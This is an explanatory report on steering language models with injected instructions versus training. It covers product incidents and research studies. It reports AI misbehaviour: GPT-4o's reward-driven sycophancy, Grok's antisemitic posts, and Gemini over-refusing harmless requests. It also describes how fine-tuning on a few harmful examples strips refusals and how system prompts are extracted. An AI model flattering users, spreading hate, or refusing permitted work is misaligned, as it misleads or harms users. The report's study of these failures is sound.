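Repeating an instruction does not help if the prompt writer has misunderstood the conversation, because repetition only makes the target model more likely to follow the wrong instruction.

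## What has happened when companies injected instructions into their products?

Companies add instructions to their products all the time, and outsiders usually hear about one only after it has caused trouble. Outsiders can learn from these cases how injected instructions fail and how companies repair them, but not how often either happens, because they don't know how many instructions caused no trouble. In most of the known cases, the company at fault is also the main source for what went wrong.

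### ChatGPT and the people in its pictures

In October 2023 OpenAI built its image generator DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT. ChatGPT writes the prompts by expanding the user's request into a longer description, which it sends to DALL·E 3. A short request leaves most of a picture's details unspecified, so the system has to fill them in.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains why the company also used this step to vary the people shown. In an early trial, most of the people in users' images appeared white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned the system prompt that tells ChatGPT how to rewrite requests. ChatGPT was supposed to specify a person's appearance if a request such as "A portrait of a veterinarian" left it open.

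OpenAI scored six versions of the system on how well the rewritten prompts matched its aims:

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine several tests and are meaningful only relative to each other. Better instructions added 3.2 points, while a second rewrite added at least 10. OpenAI still launched the version that scored 64.0, the second lowest of the six, because a second rewrite would have made the product slower and more complex.

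OpenAI admits that early versions of the rewriting also added details where none belonged. In a scene about tiny potato kings in a potato palace, the rewritten prompt put a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. Even adding one word, "Japanese", to a description of an old man in a park changed the background as well as the man.

Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested the product from the outside in *Rendering misrepresentation*. When they asked for "a group of rich people", ChatGPT wrote a prompt that began "A diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked only for "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it. When they asked for "a successful person", all 20 pictures showed people who appeared to be young white men. None of those 20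 rewritten prompts specified gender, age or ethnicity, so those traits came from DALL·E 3.

A leaked copy of ChatGPT's instructions may explain this pattern. According to the news site The Decoder, the instructions allowed ChatGPT to use "diverse" only for groups of more than three people, and required it to specify traits such as gender and race where bias was a known problem, such as in occupations. "A successful person" is not a group and names no occupation, so ChatGPT could easily have treated both rules as irrelevant. If the text is authentic and was still in use when Baum and Villasenor ran their tests, the pattern arose partly because neither rule clearly covered such prompts.

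Rewriting users' prompts can also make it harder for them to get the picture they want. The Decoder describes an experiment at UC Berkeley in which 1,891 people used different image generators. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed nearly 58% of that advantage.

OpenAI used stronger measures to prevent pictures of public figures. ChatGPT might change "Lebron James" to "a professional basketball player", but it could also refuse the request, and a classifier checked the finished image. OpenAI tested the system on 500 requests from the early trial that were likely to produce a picture of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image generator's own safeguards blocked 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a public figure. The test did not measure the effect of rewriting separately, but rewriting clearly was not the only effective safeguard, since refusals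 and blocks stopped well over half of the requests.

### Gemini's historical pictures

ChatGPT applied its diversity rule too rarely, but Google's Gemini diversified pictures of people even where it made no sense. In February 2024, soon after Google let the chatbot generate pictures of people, users showed that it was producing images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* also reported that the chatbot seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white men. Google then stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

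In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that people who ask for football players may want to see a range of ethnicities, but Google's "tuning" to provide that range failed to account for cases that clearly should not show one. He wrote that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests (over-refusal).

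Raghavan did not mention hidden prompt text, and "tuning" could mean that Google had changed the model's weights, its instructions or both. Platformer attributed the pictures to Gemini rewriting users' requests, as ChatGPT did. This is plausible, and Platformer's writer had previously seen ChatGPT add gender and racial diversity to his requests. But Google's account does not confirm it, so Gemini is weaker evidence about injected instructions than DALL·E 3, where OpenAI itself described the mechanism.

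Google said it would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. The problem may have been bigger than one badly worded sentence, or Google may have been just as careful about a small change because it faced so much criticism.

Whatever the mechanism, Google had applied a norm without checking whether the context called for it. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. He thought Google's staff probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time they had.

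### Grok's 16 hours

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. Late on 7 July, a software update accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input. They were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. To find the cause, xAI's staff ran ablations, tests in which they remove part of a system to see what changes. They blamed three instructions:

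- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce any views already in a thread, including hate speech. The second line would be reasonable in many products, such as a writing assistant that needs to reflect the tone of a formal email. But a bot that follows it in a racist thread will write something racist.

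xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published its new system prompt. The published instructions for Grok also changed several times around the incident, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* document:

| Date in July 2025 | Change to the published instructions |
|---|---|
| Holiday weekend of 4 July | xAI adds a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims |
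| 9 July | xAI deletes that line |
| 12 July | xAI adds a line allowing politically incorrect replies if they are well substantiated |
| 15 July | xAI deletes a line allowing vulgarity and tells Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |

Users had complained about Grok before the outdated instructions took effect. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported accusations of a rightward tilt after xAI told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. In one reply, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". A few striking replies cannot show that the new instruction caused a general shift, because users share the replies that surprise them.

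The published line about politically incorrect claims closely resembles the first of the three lines that xAI blamed, but it is not one of them. It may have contributed, though only xAI could test this by running the same system with and without it. Someone who read only the published prompt might have concluded that this line was the whole cause.

Ablations that remove one line at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to produce a bad reply, removing only one won't prevent it, so engineers would wrongly clear both. xAI mentioned several ablations and other experiments, so it may have tested combinations, but its statement included no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with or without each line.

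xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports. Musk's own explanations varied. He first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer. On 12 July he posted that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the model underlying the chatbot. Maginative reproduces the post, in which he described the difficulty as avoiding both "MechaHitler" and an excessively left-wing Grok.

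The two accounts could both be true. The outdated lines may have triggered the posts on 8 July, while the model's training left it with tendencies that no wording could fully control. If a prompt mostly selects from what a model has already learned, an instruction to match a hateful thread can work only if the model can write in that style. Most large models probably can, because they learned from text that includes hate speech, so this ability does not mean that xAI's model was unusually bad.

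Both accounts come from the company's side, and both were convenient for it. Blaming old code protected the reputation of xAI's models in the week it launched Grok 4, and Musk's explanation came with a promise that the next foundation model would be much better. *Who Controls the Conversation?* instead attributes the July posts to "unauthorized changes", which does not match xAI's July statement about an update with unexpected effects. xAI had blamed an unauthorized change for a separate incident in May.

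Within days, xAI was editing the prompt again. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation of two problems with Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI. The company addressed both problems by changing the prompts, including adding the line about independent analysis on 15 July. The later model was finding publicity about the original incident online, so the company needed a new instruction to deal with it.

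### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 the failure began in training, and an injected instruction was the first repair. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
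| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Released the update |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI could change the prompt the same night it recognised the problem. Restoring the old model took longer because the company had to keep the service stable. The restoration was still quick, but only because a suitable older model existed. Training a corrected one would presumably have taken much longer.

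OpenAI changed the prompt but still withdrew the update. It said it made the change to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", which implies that some remained, but it published no measurements of flattery before and after. A better prompt might have worked, or OpenAI might have withdrawn the model even if the flattery had stopped, since the same training could have caused other problems. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can change a prompt quickly, but weaker evidence about how much of the problem the change fixed.

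OpenAI traced the flattery to its reward signals. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the results of standard tests and a small user trial also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway.

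Outsiders initially suspected the system prompt, partly because Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, posted that the model had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator then claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the fix. Willison (2025) compared the two. The earlier prompt told GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe", and the later one told it to be direct and avoid flattery.

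The comparison seemed to reveal the cause, but Willison later added that OpenAI had denied that the line about the user's vibe was responsible. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The leak was useful evidence of what OpenAI had changed, but even if every word was genuine, it could not establish which change mattered. The line about the user's vibe also resembles the instruction to reflect a post's tone that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour. If both companies are right, nearly the same instruction helped cause hate speech in xAI's product but was harmless in OpenAI's.

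### A word limit that made Claude worse at coding

The best-measured failure among these cases began on 16 April 2026, when Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code, its programming assistant, less wordy. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply.

Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks without finding any loss of quality. After users complained about Claude Code, the company ran broader ablations and found a 3% drop in quality for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic says the instruction lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

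A loss of this size is hard to detect. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of coding tasks and the new instruction reduces that to 77%. If each version were tested on a separate set of 300 tasks, chance alone would typically shift the difference between their scores by about 3.4 percentage points, more than the real loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would need about 2,900 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks could reduce that number, but a small test would still often miss the loss.

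User complaints did not identify the cause either. Two other changes had also made Claude Code worse over the preceding weeks: a reduction in the default amount of reasoning and a bug that kept deleting the record of Claude's earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic said that at first it could not easily tell the reports from normal variation in feedback.

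Anthropic measured the figure in its own tests, but it had little reason to invent a fault in its own product. The case also suggests that the number of scandals is a poor guide to the number of failures. A 3% loss doesn't produce a shocking screenshot, and Anthropic might have kept the instruction much longer if the two other problems had not prompted an investigation.

### Claude's reminders

Anthropic also injects text during conversations. In a description of its safeguards, Anthropic says it can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware. It calls this "response steering."

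Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, a Spanish documentation page that gives the prompt in English, describes a reminder meant to help Claude remember instructions it might otherwise forget in long conversations. The January 2026 version of the prompt tells Claude to follow this reminder where relevant and otherwise continue normally.

That last instruction is a sensible precaution because it lets Claude ignore any part of the reminder that does not fit, such as when someone is discussing a parent's funeral. However, it relies on the target model to judge relevance, and a model that has lost track of its original instructions may also misjudge whether the reminder applies.

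Anthropic's published prompt gives the reminders' names and purpose but not their wording. So when a user posts what looks like a reminder, or complains that one made Claude colder, nobody outside the company can check the text against an official copy. These documents are good evidence that a major company uses per-input prompts, but they don't report how often the reminders appear or whether they improve replies.

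Other parts of Claude's instructions also remain private. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its website and mobile apps but not those for Claude Code or Cowork, its assistant for office tasks. In an unconfirmed description of its input, Claude Fable 5.1 listed unpublished blocks on memory, past chats and creating files.

The published part of Fable 5.1's prompt forbids Claude to draw known characters. In one of its examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the reply declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Claude the same request, the reply also featured an axolotl on a skateboard, in nearly the same words as the example. This shows how closely a model can copy an example that the user never sees, though one trial with the prompt's own example is weak evidence about other requests.

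Willison also used another company's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to summarise what had changed since the previous version. According to that summary, Anthropic had removed rules meant to discourage emotional dependence, including one against inviting users to keep talking. That would be an important change for an assistant that talks to grieving people. But readers can't tell from the published text whether Anthropic abandoned the aim, trained the behaviour into the model or moved the rules to an unpublished block.

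### The argument over hidden instructions

For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, researchers collected 1,309 system prompts, only 32 of which came from official channels. The rest came from public collections that included leaked prompts and instructions for custom chatbots. The researchers cross-checked prompts from open-source systems against the code, but this was not possible for closed products.

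The researchers then surveyed 109 people. Participants overwhelmingly wanted to know about system prompts and have some control over them, and they cared particularly about privacy and freedom from bias. The result is unsurprising, since the survey explained system prompts before asking about transparency, and participants gave up nothing by favoring it. It does not show how many people would read published prompts, some of which run to hundreds of lines.

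A stronger argument for disclosure is that users may otherwise blame or credit the wrong thing. If a chatbot suddenly becomes cold, a user may think the model disapproves of them when the company has only added a sentence to its prompt. Prompts can also change quickly. According to the paper, Anthropic went within months from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic versions of it. Without a public record, users would notice a different reply but not know that the rule had changed.

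Publishing prompts can also help users catch mistakes. In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's published prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out and was glad to have kept the prompts open (Fortune, 2025). He blamed an employee and said Musk was not involved. Users could verify the line and its removal, but not his account of who was responsible.

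Companies may keep prompts private to protect their methods from competitors, make attacks harder and prevent users from finding ways around safety rules. The commercial reason may be legitimate, although Anthropic and xAI publish long prompts and continue to compete. Secrecy protects against attacks less than it seems to, because people regularly extract prompts anyway. One public collection of extracted prompts that the researchers used had 65,900 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like. Secrecy therefore hides prompts from ordinary users more effectively than from determined attackers.

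The third reason is more persuasive for text that a classifier triggers. Someone who knew which words triggered a malware warning could avoid them. But the wording of a reminder is separate from the conditions that trigger it. Anthropic could publish the text of its long-conversation reminder without revealing how its malware classifier works. Users could then tell whether a sudden change in tone came from that reminder.

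Publishing prompts is useful only if the model receives the published text. In July 2025, old instructions reached xAI's model through another part of its software, even though the company's prompts were public. A dated record of all the text added to a conversation would have made this easier to detect. To learn what each line does, outsiders would also need to run the model with and without it, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* notes that developers rarely report such tests.

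## How does prompt steering compare with training the model?

When GPT-4o flattered its users, OpenAI could both rewrite the system prompt and restore older weights. A deployer that relies on another company's model can usually change only the prompt. How much this limits the deployer depends on how much better training would have worked than prompting on the same task.

Asawa and colleagues measured this on translation from Kalamang. They used a target model whose weights they could change, Qwen2.5 7B. In one run, they trained the smaller Qwen2.5 3B to write advice for it. In another, they trained Qwen2.5 7B itself, also with reinforcement learning and for the same 20 passes through the data:

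| Qwen2.5 7B | chrF | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 31.17 | – |
| With a trained prompt writer | 38.98 | 7.81 |
| Trained directly | 42.38 | 11.21 |

The prompt writer recovered about 70% (7.81 / 11.21) of the gain from direct training. This figure comes from one task with 50 test examples, and the share could be very different elsewhere. In Petrov and colleagues' digit-sorting experiment, a trained prefix recovered none of the gain from fine-tuning because the model lacked the skill.

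A prompt writer can also steer a model that only its provider can train, an advantage this comparison leaves out. On the same translation task, GPT-4o mini scored 45.8 with its own prompt writer, and GPT-5 scored 46.2 without one. Both beat the directly trained Qwen model. For a deployer choosing between training a small model and prompting a large one, the choice of model may matter more than the method of control.

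### Prompts against fine-tuning on 500 concepts

*AxBench* compared the methods on a broader task, bringing a given concept into replies to unrelated instructions. It used 500 concepts in each of four test settings, two for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B. Fine-tuning used 72 example replies per concept, written by GPT-4o mini. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 separately for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

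The table averages the scores from each model's two settings. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's activations, but *AxBench* counts it as fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into thousands of features, each of which ideally represents one concept, so that adjusting a feature can strengthen or weaken its concept.

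| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting came first overall, but its lead came entirely from the larger model. On the 2B model, it was level with LoReFT and only slightly ahead of full fine-tuning. The larger model probably follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not the other methods. Fine-tuning was also limited by having only 72 replies to train on, far fewer than a developer would use to shape a product. The result therefore applies to a deployer with a modest dataset and is little evidence of what a developer's own training can do.

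A better training method allowed LoRA to outscore prompting in one of the small-model settings, but not in a large-model setting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected behaviour instead of from good examples alone. On one of the 2B settings, RePS raised LoRA's score from 0.641 to 0.793, above prompting at 0.731. On a 9B setting, it raised LoRA's score only from 0.602 to 0.631, while prompting scored 1.075.

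Two studies from 2026 challenged the low scores for activation steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the sparse autoencoders had done badly because their features were poorly labelled. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using user-written tags from Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, but prompting remained ahead. They also found that the judge had given 0 points for the concept to some replies that clearly contained it, so some of the scores are wrong.

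Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, beat prompting by training an activation edit to imitate what a prompt does inside the model. The edit scored 0.871 against prompting's 0.731 in a 2B setting, and 1.120 against 1.075 in a 9B setting. The improvement came from replies that expressed the concept more strongly, but the 2B model's replies also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

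However, prompting did better on formatting instructions, where Gemma 2 9B produced the right format 85.7% of the time when prompted, compared with 71.9% for the best edit. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as "include two sections". A prompt can state the number, but the edit represents one fixed attribute, so it cannot distinguish two sections from three.

*AxBench* and both of these studies tested models only up to 9 billion parameters, as did the 2026 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, which did not include fine-tuning. Commercial models are much larger. If prompting continues to benefit from better instruction-following, its lead over a small fine-tuning job should grow with model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

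### Teaching values with 80 written answers

Training a model to behave well on sensitive subjects takes more preparation than adding a concept such as carrots to a reply, because someone has to decide what good behaviour is. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes a way to do this training with a very small dataset.

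They chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote a position on each. The position on human characteristics, for example, was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad topics such as history and science, and ten targeted categories where the model had initially done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, so the dataset contained at most 27,200 words.

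Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these answers. Any well-edited text might improve a model's output, so they also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. All the models then answered new questions on the eight categories. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. Perspective API scored each answer's toxicity.

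The models trained on the 80 answers had better ratings and lower toxicity scores than the original models. The control models' toxicity was in between, so good writing helped a little but the chosen values helped more. The largest model improved most, and its accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's on most tests of general ability.

The test was fairly easy because its questions had the same form as the training data and covered the same categories. In a different check, where the models completed phrases such as "She was very", training removed some slurs and stereotypes but introduced others. "Tomboy" became a prominent word for women, and the largest model's most common word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that the positions reflected American law and priorities.

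Their experiment did not test the original model with the written positions in its prompt, so it cannot show that training was necessary. GPT-3 had not been specially trained to follow instructions at that time, so a prompt would probably have worked less well than it would with a current model.

A deployer could train the model on examples of messages about illness and death, but the model would have to infer the rule behind them. If every example about a death was a request for a letter to a manager, the model might learn to be formal whenever someone mentions a death, even in its own condolences. The deployer can specify in an instruction that the formal tone is only for the letter.

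Developers now shape a model's behaviour with far more than 80 answers. But training the model again for another purpose can remove a behaviour that earlier training established, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

### How further training removes safety

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how little training it takes to undo a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant complied with harmful requests, then gave it 520 other harmful requests:

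| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 10 harmful examples | 85.2% |
| 50 harmful examples | 90.2% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.4% |
| 100 harmful and 100 safe examples | 0.2% |

The figures were measured by searching for standard refusal phrases, so a useless answer counts as a success for the attacker. Such miscounting cannot explain a jump from 0.2% to 85.2%. A second model, Vicuna 7B, lost its refusals in the same way, and adding safe examples protected it too.

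Peng and colleagues looked for the reason by changing the models' weights at random. For a random direction d and a size α, they tested the model with weights

new weights = original weights + α × d

and increased α step by step. Small changes left the refusals intact. At a certain distance, the refusals disappeared almost all at once, while scores on tests of mathematics, history and policy fell without any such cliff. The researchers call the region around the original weights a safety basin. Training on harmful examples pushed Llama 2 out of its basin within five passes through the data, and mixing in safe examples kept it inside.

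This makes fine-tuning hard to monitor. A model near the edge of its basin can still refuse every dangerous request, and a little more training may remove most of its refusals without much effect on its other abilities. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which even harmless training examples weakened a model's safety. A deployer who fine-tunes a model on kind replies to bereaved people should therefore retest whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

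The same study measured the effect of a system prompt. The score below is the average percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses across many random changes to its weights, up to half their original size. A high score means that the model is safe and stays safe when its weights change.

| Model | No system prompt | Its own default prompt | Llama 2's default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.32 |
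| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 81.10 | – | 90.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 85.66 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 73.69 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 80.18 |

Llama 2's default prompt explicitly tells the model to be safe, and every model did better with it than with no prompt. Peng and colleagues say it improves safety universally, though two of the models did even better with their own default prompts. A prompt raised the scores of the two Llama models, which refuse well without one, by fewer than 10 points, and that of Mistral v0.1 by more than 50.

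Safety instructions in the prompt did not keep a model safe after fine-tuning had removed its safety training. Peng and colleagues kept each model's system prompt in place before and after fine-tuning, so Llama 2 still had its safety instructions when it answered 95.4% of the harmful requests. The instructions no longer worked because fine-tuning had changed the weights that determined how the model responded to them.

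### Six practical differences

Neither method is better in every respect. The table compares them on six points and gives the kind of evidence behind each one.

| | Auxiliary prompt | Training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Often the same day | Slower, unless an older version is ready | One case, GPT-4o |
| Cost per reply | Extra text, and sometimes a second model | None for the behaviour itself | Argument alone |
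| Reversibility | Delete the text | Restore a saved copy of the weights | Mostly argument, with GPT-4o as an example |
| Readability | People can read the instruction but may misjudge its effect | People can read the training examples but not the weights | A test by Agrawal and colleagues for prompts, argument for training |
| Side effects on other skills | Small in some tests, large in others | Small in some tests, large in others | Separate measurements by Asawa and colleagues, Solaiman and Dennison and Peng and colleagues |
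| Resistance to contrary text | Often weak | Often stronger | Measurements by Wallace and colleagues and in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* |

Changing a prompt is less quick than it seems, because an instruction that takes minutes to write takes longer to test. Anthropic tested its word limit for Claude Code for weeks and still missed a loss of quality. A deployer who tests a prompt as thoroughly as a newly trained model loses much of the time saved by not training. In an emergency, though, a company may reasonably accept a poorly tested prompt, since it can delete the prompt an hour later.

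Whether prompting or fine-tuning is cheaper depends on how many replies the deployer expects to send. As an invented example, suppose fine-tuning costs $2,000 and prompting uses a 400-token instruction at $1 per million tokens. The instruction adds $0.0004 to each reply, so fine-tuning becomes cheaper after 5 million replies. That number would be higher if a static prompt were cached, and lower if the prompt writer were itself a large model or if the target model answered twice, as in the three-step design. The calculation assumes that the provider charges the same to run a fine-tuned model as a standard one.

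Training is reversible in principle if the developer saves a copy of the original weights. LoRA makes this easy because the deployer can remove the extra weights, which are separate. Reversal is harder when one update combines many changes, since restoring the old version also discards the improvements. With a prompt, a deployer can delete one line and keep the rest, though the remaining lines may then affect the model differently.

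The studies measured different side effects, and none ran both methods through the same test. Asawa and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on the MATH-500 mathematics problems with advice from prompt writers they had trained for personal preferences. The model's accuracy was essentially the same as without the advice. They attribute this to leaving the model's weights unchanged, which rules out catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training.

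Prompt steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any harm from bad advice ends when the deployer removes the text. Any damage from fine-tuning persists in every conversation, including those unrelated to the purpose of the training. Bad advice can still do harm while it is in the prompt, as happened with the untrained prompt writer on tax questions.

The evidence favours training over prompting when other text in the input contradicts the instruction. Wallace and colleagues found that training a model to rank its instructions protected it much better than describing the ranking in a system message. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* found a similar result when suppressing a concept in Gemma 3 models. Attacks in the user's message overcame a prompt that forbade the concept, but not a trained activation edit. A likely reason is that the user's words can weaken the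 prompt's effect on the model, whereas the edit acts on the activations whatever those words are.

The same resistance to contrary text is a disadvantage when that text comes from the deployer, as Dong and colleagues found with models told to play a child or a weak student. A company that trains an assistant to offer condolences after every mention of a death will find it harder to turn this off for a genealogist, who mentions deaths often.

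### Training a model to act as if the prompt were there

A developer can combine the two methods by first finding a prompt that works and then training the model to behave the same way without it. Researchers call this context distillation. Let p₀ be the original model, s the prompt, and p_θ the model in training, whose weights are θ. The training looks for weights that minimise

average over x of D[ p₀(y | s, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ]

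The prompt s appears only on the left. The original model receives it, and the model in training has to give the same replies from the user's message alone. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D[p ‖ q] = sum over all y of p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)]

Take again the first word of the bereaved employee's letter. With the prompt, the original model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.6, "Hi" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Without it, "Dear" has 0.3 and "Hi" 0.6. At the start of training, the divergence is

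0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.21

If training changes the probability of "Dear" to 0.5 and of "Hi" to 0.4, the divergence falls to about 0.02. It reaches zero when the unprompted model gives exactly the same probabilities as the prompted one.

The messages x matter as much as the prompt. If they all come from bereaved people, nothing in the formula prevents the model from becoming formal with everyone else. The developer needs to include ordinary messages too, so that the model learns when the prompt makes no difference.

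With a per-input prompt, s changes with x, so training teaches the model the prompt writer's judgment about each input as well as its instructions. The trained model has to recognise for itself when a user is bereaved, because no prompt will point it out. If the prompt writer misread some of the training messages, the model learns those misreadings too.

Exact distillation also copies a prompt's failures. If the prompted model writes a suitable letter 80% of the time, a perfect copy will too. A developer can instead train only on the suitable letters, with the aim of exceeding the prompted model's 80%.

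Heyman and Vandeputte used a closely related idea for their activation edit. They did not change any weights, and they matched the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. When they compared the activations for the same reply with and without a steering prompt, they found that the prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. Most activation steering pushes equally hard at every token. Their edit decides how hard to push each time:

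edit = α × max(0, a · w + b) × z

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, and z is the direction of the push. The learned numbers w and b pick out the tokens where the prompt would have acted, and α sets the overall strength. With α at 1, a token gets a push of 2z if a · w + b equals 2, and no push if it equals −1.

To teach the edit a personality trait, they trained it only on prompted replies that were coherent and clearly showed the trait. They then tested it on sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up, adjusting its strength so that its replies were as coherent as prompted ones. The edit produced slightly stronger traits than prompting in two Llama models (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7) and much stronger ones in Qwen2.5 7B (83.9 against 71.6).

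In most layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the edited activations for sycophancy were also closer to those from the original prompt than activations from a differently worded sycophancy prompt were. This supports the idea that a model can behave as if an instruction were present without its text, though the study did not test whether the effect lasts through a long conversation.

Combining a prompt with an edit to one layer of the model worked better on formatting instructions than using either alone. Gemma 2 9B produced the right format 93.1% of the time with both, compared with 85.7% with only the prompt. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but the coherence score of its replies fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

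Distillation removes the need to process the prompt on each request and leaves no prompt text for a user to extract. But people can no longer read the rule, and a deployer who wants to change "formal" to "warm" has to train the model again.

### Training a model to obey its settings

The opposite combination keeps the prompt text and trains the model to respond to it. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) trains a model to obey safety settings in its prompt. A publisher of crime fiction could then allow descriptions of violence that a school would forbid, and both could use the same weights.

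For this to work, the training has to include the same request under different settings, with a different correct reply for each. If a request for a murder scene always came with the publisher's settings, the model could learn to write murder scenes and ignore the settings. The developer also has to decide which settings no customer may choose, and train the model to follow those limits regardless of its prompt.

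Training a model to obey settings in its prompt gives more power to whoever writes the prompt. In the human-rights study by Samway and colleagues, a system prompt could already reverse some models' positions, and this training would tend to make such reversals easier. It also makes it more important to distinguish the deployer's text from a user's imitation of it, because a user who successfully posed as the deployer could unlock everything the deployer is allowed to see.

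Ordinary prompt steering already relies on training to some extent, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline in *AxBench* because Gemma's developers had trained the model to do exactly what the test required. An auxiliary prompt's success therefore depends partly on earlier training, and the same instruction may have a different effect after a provider updates the target model.
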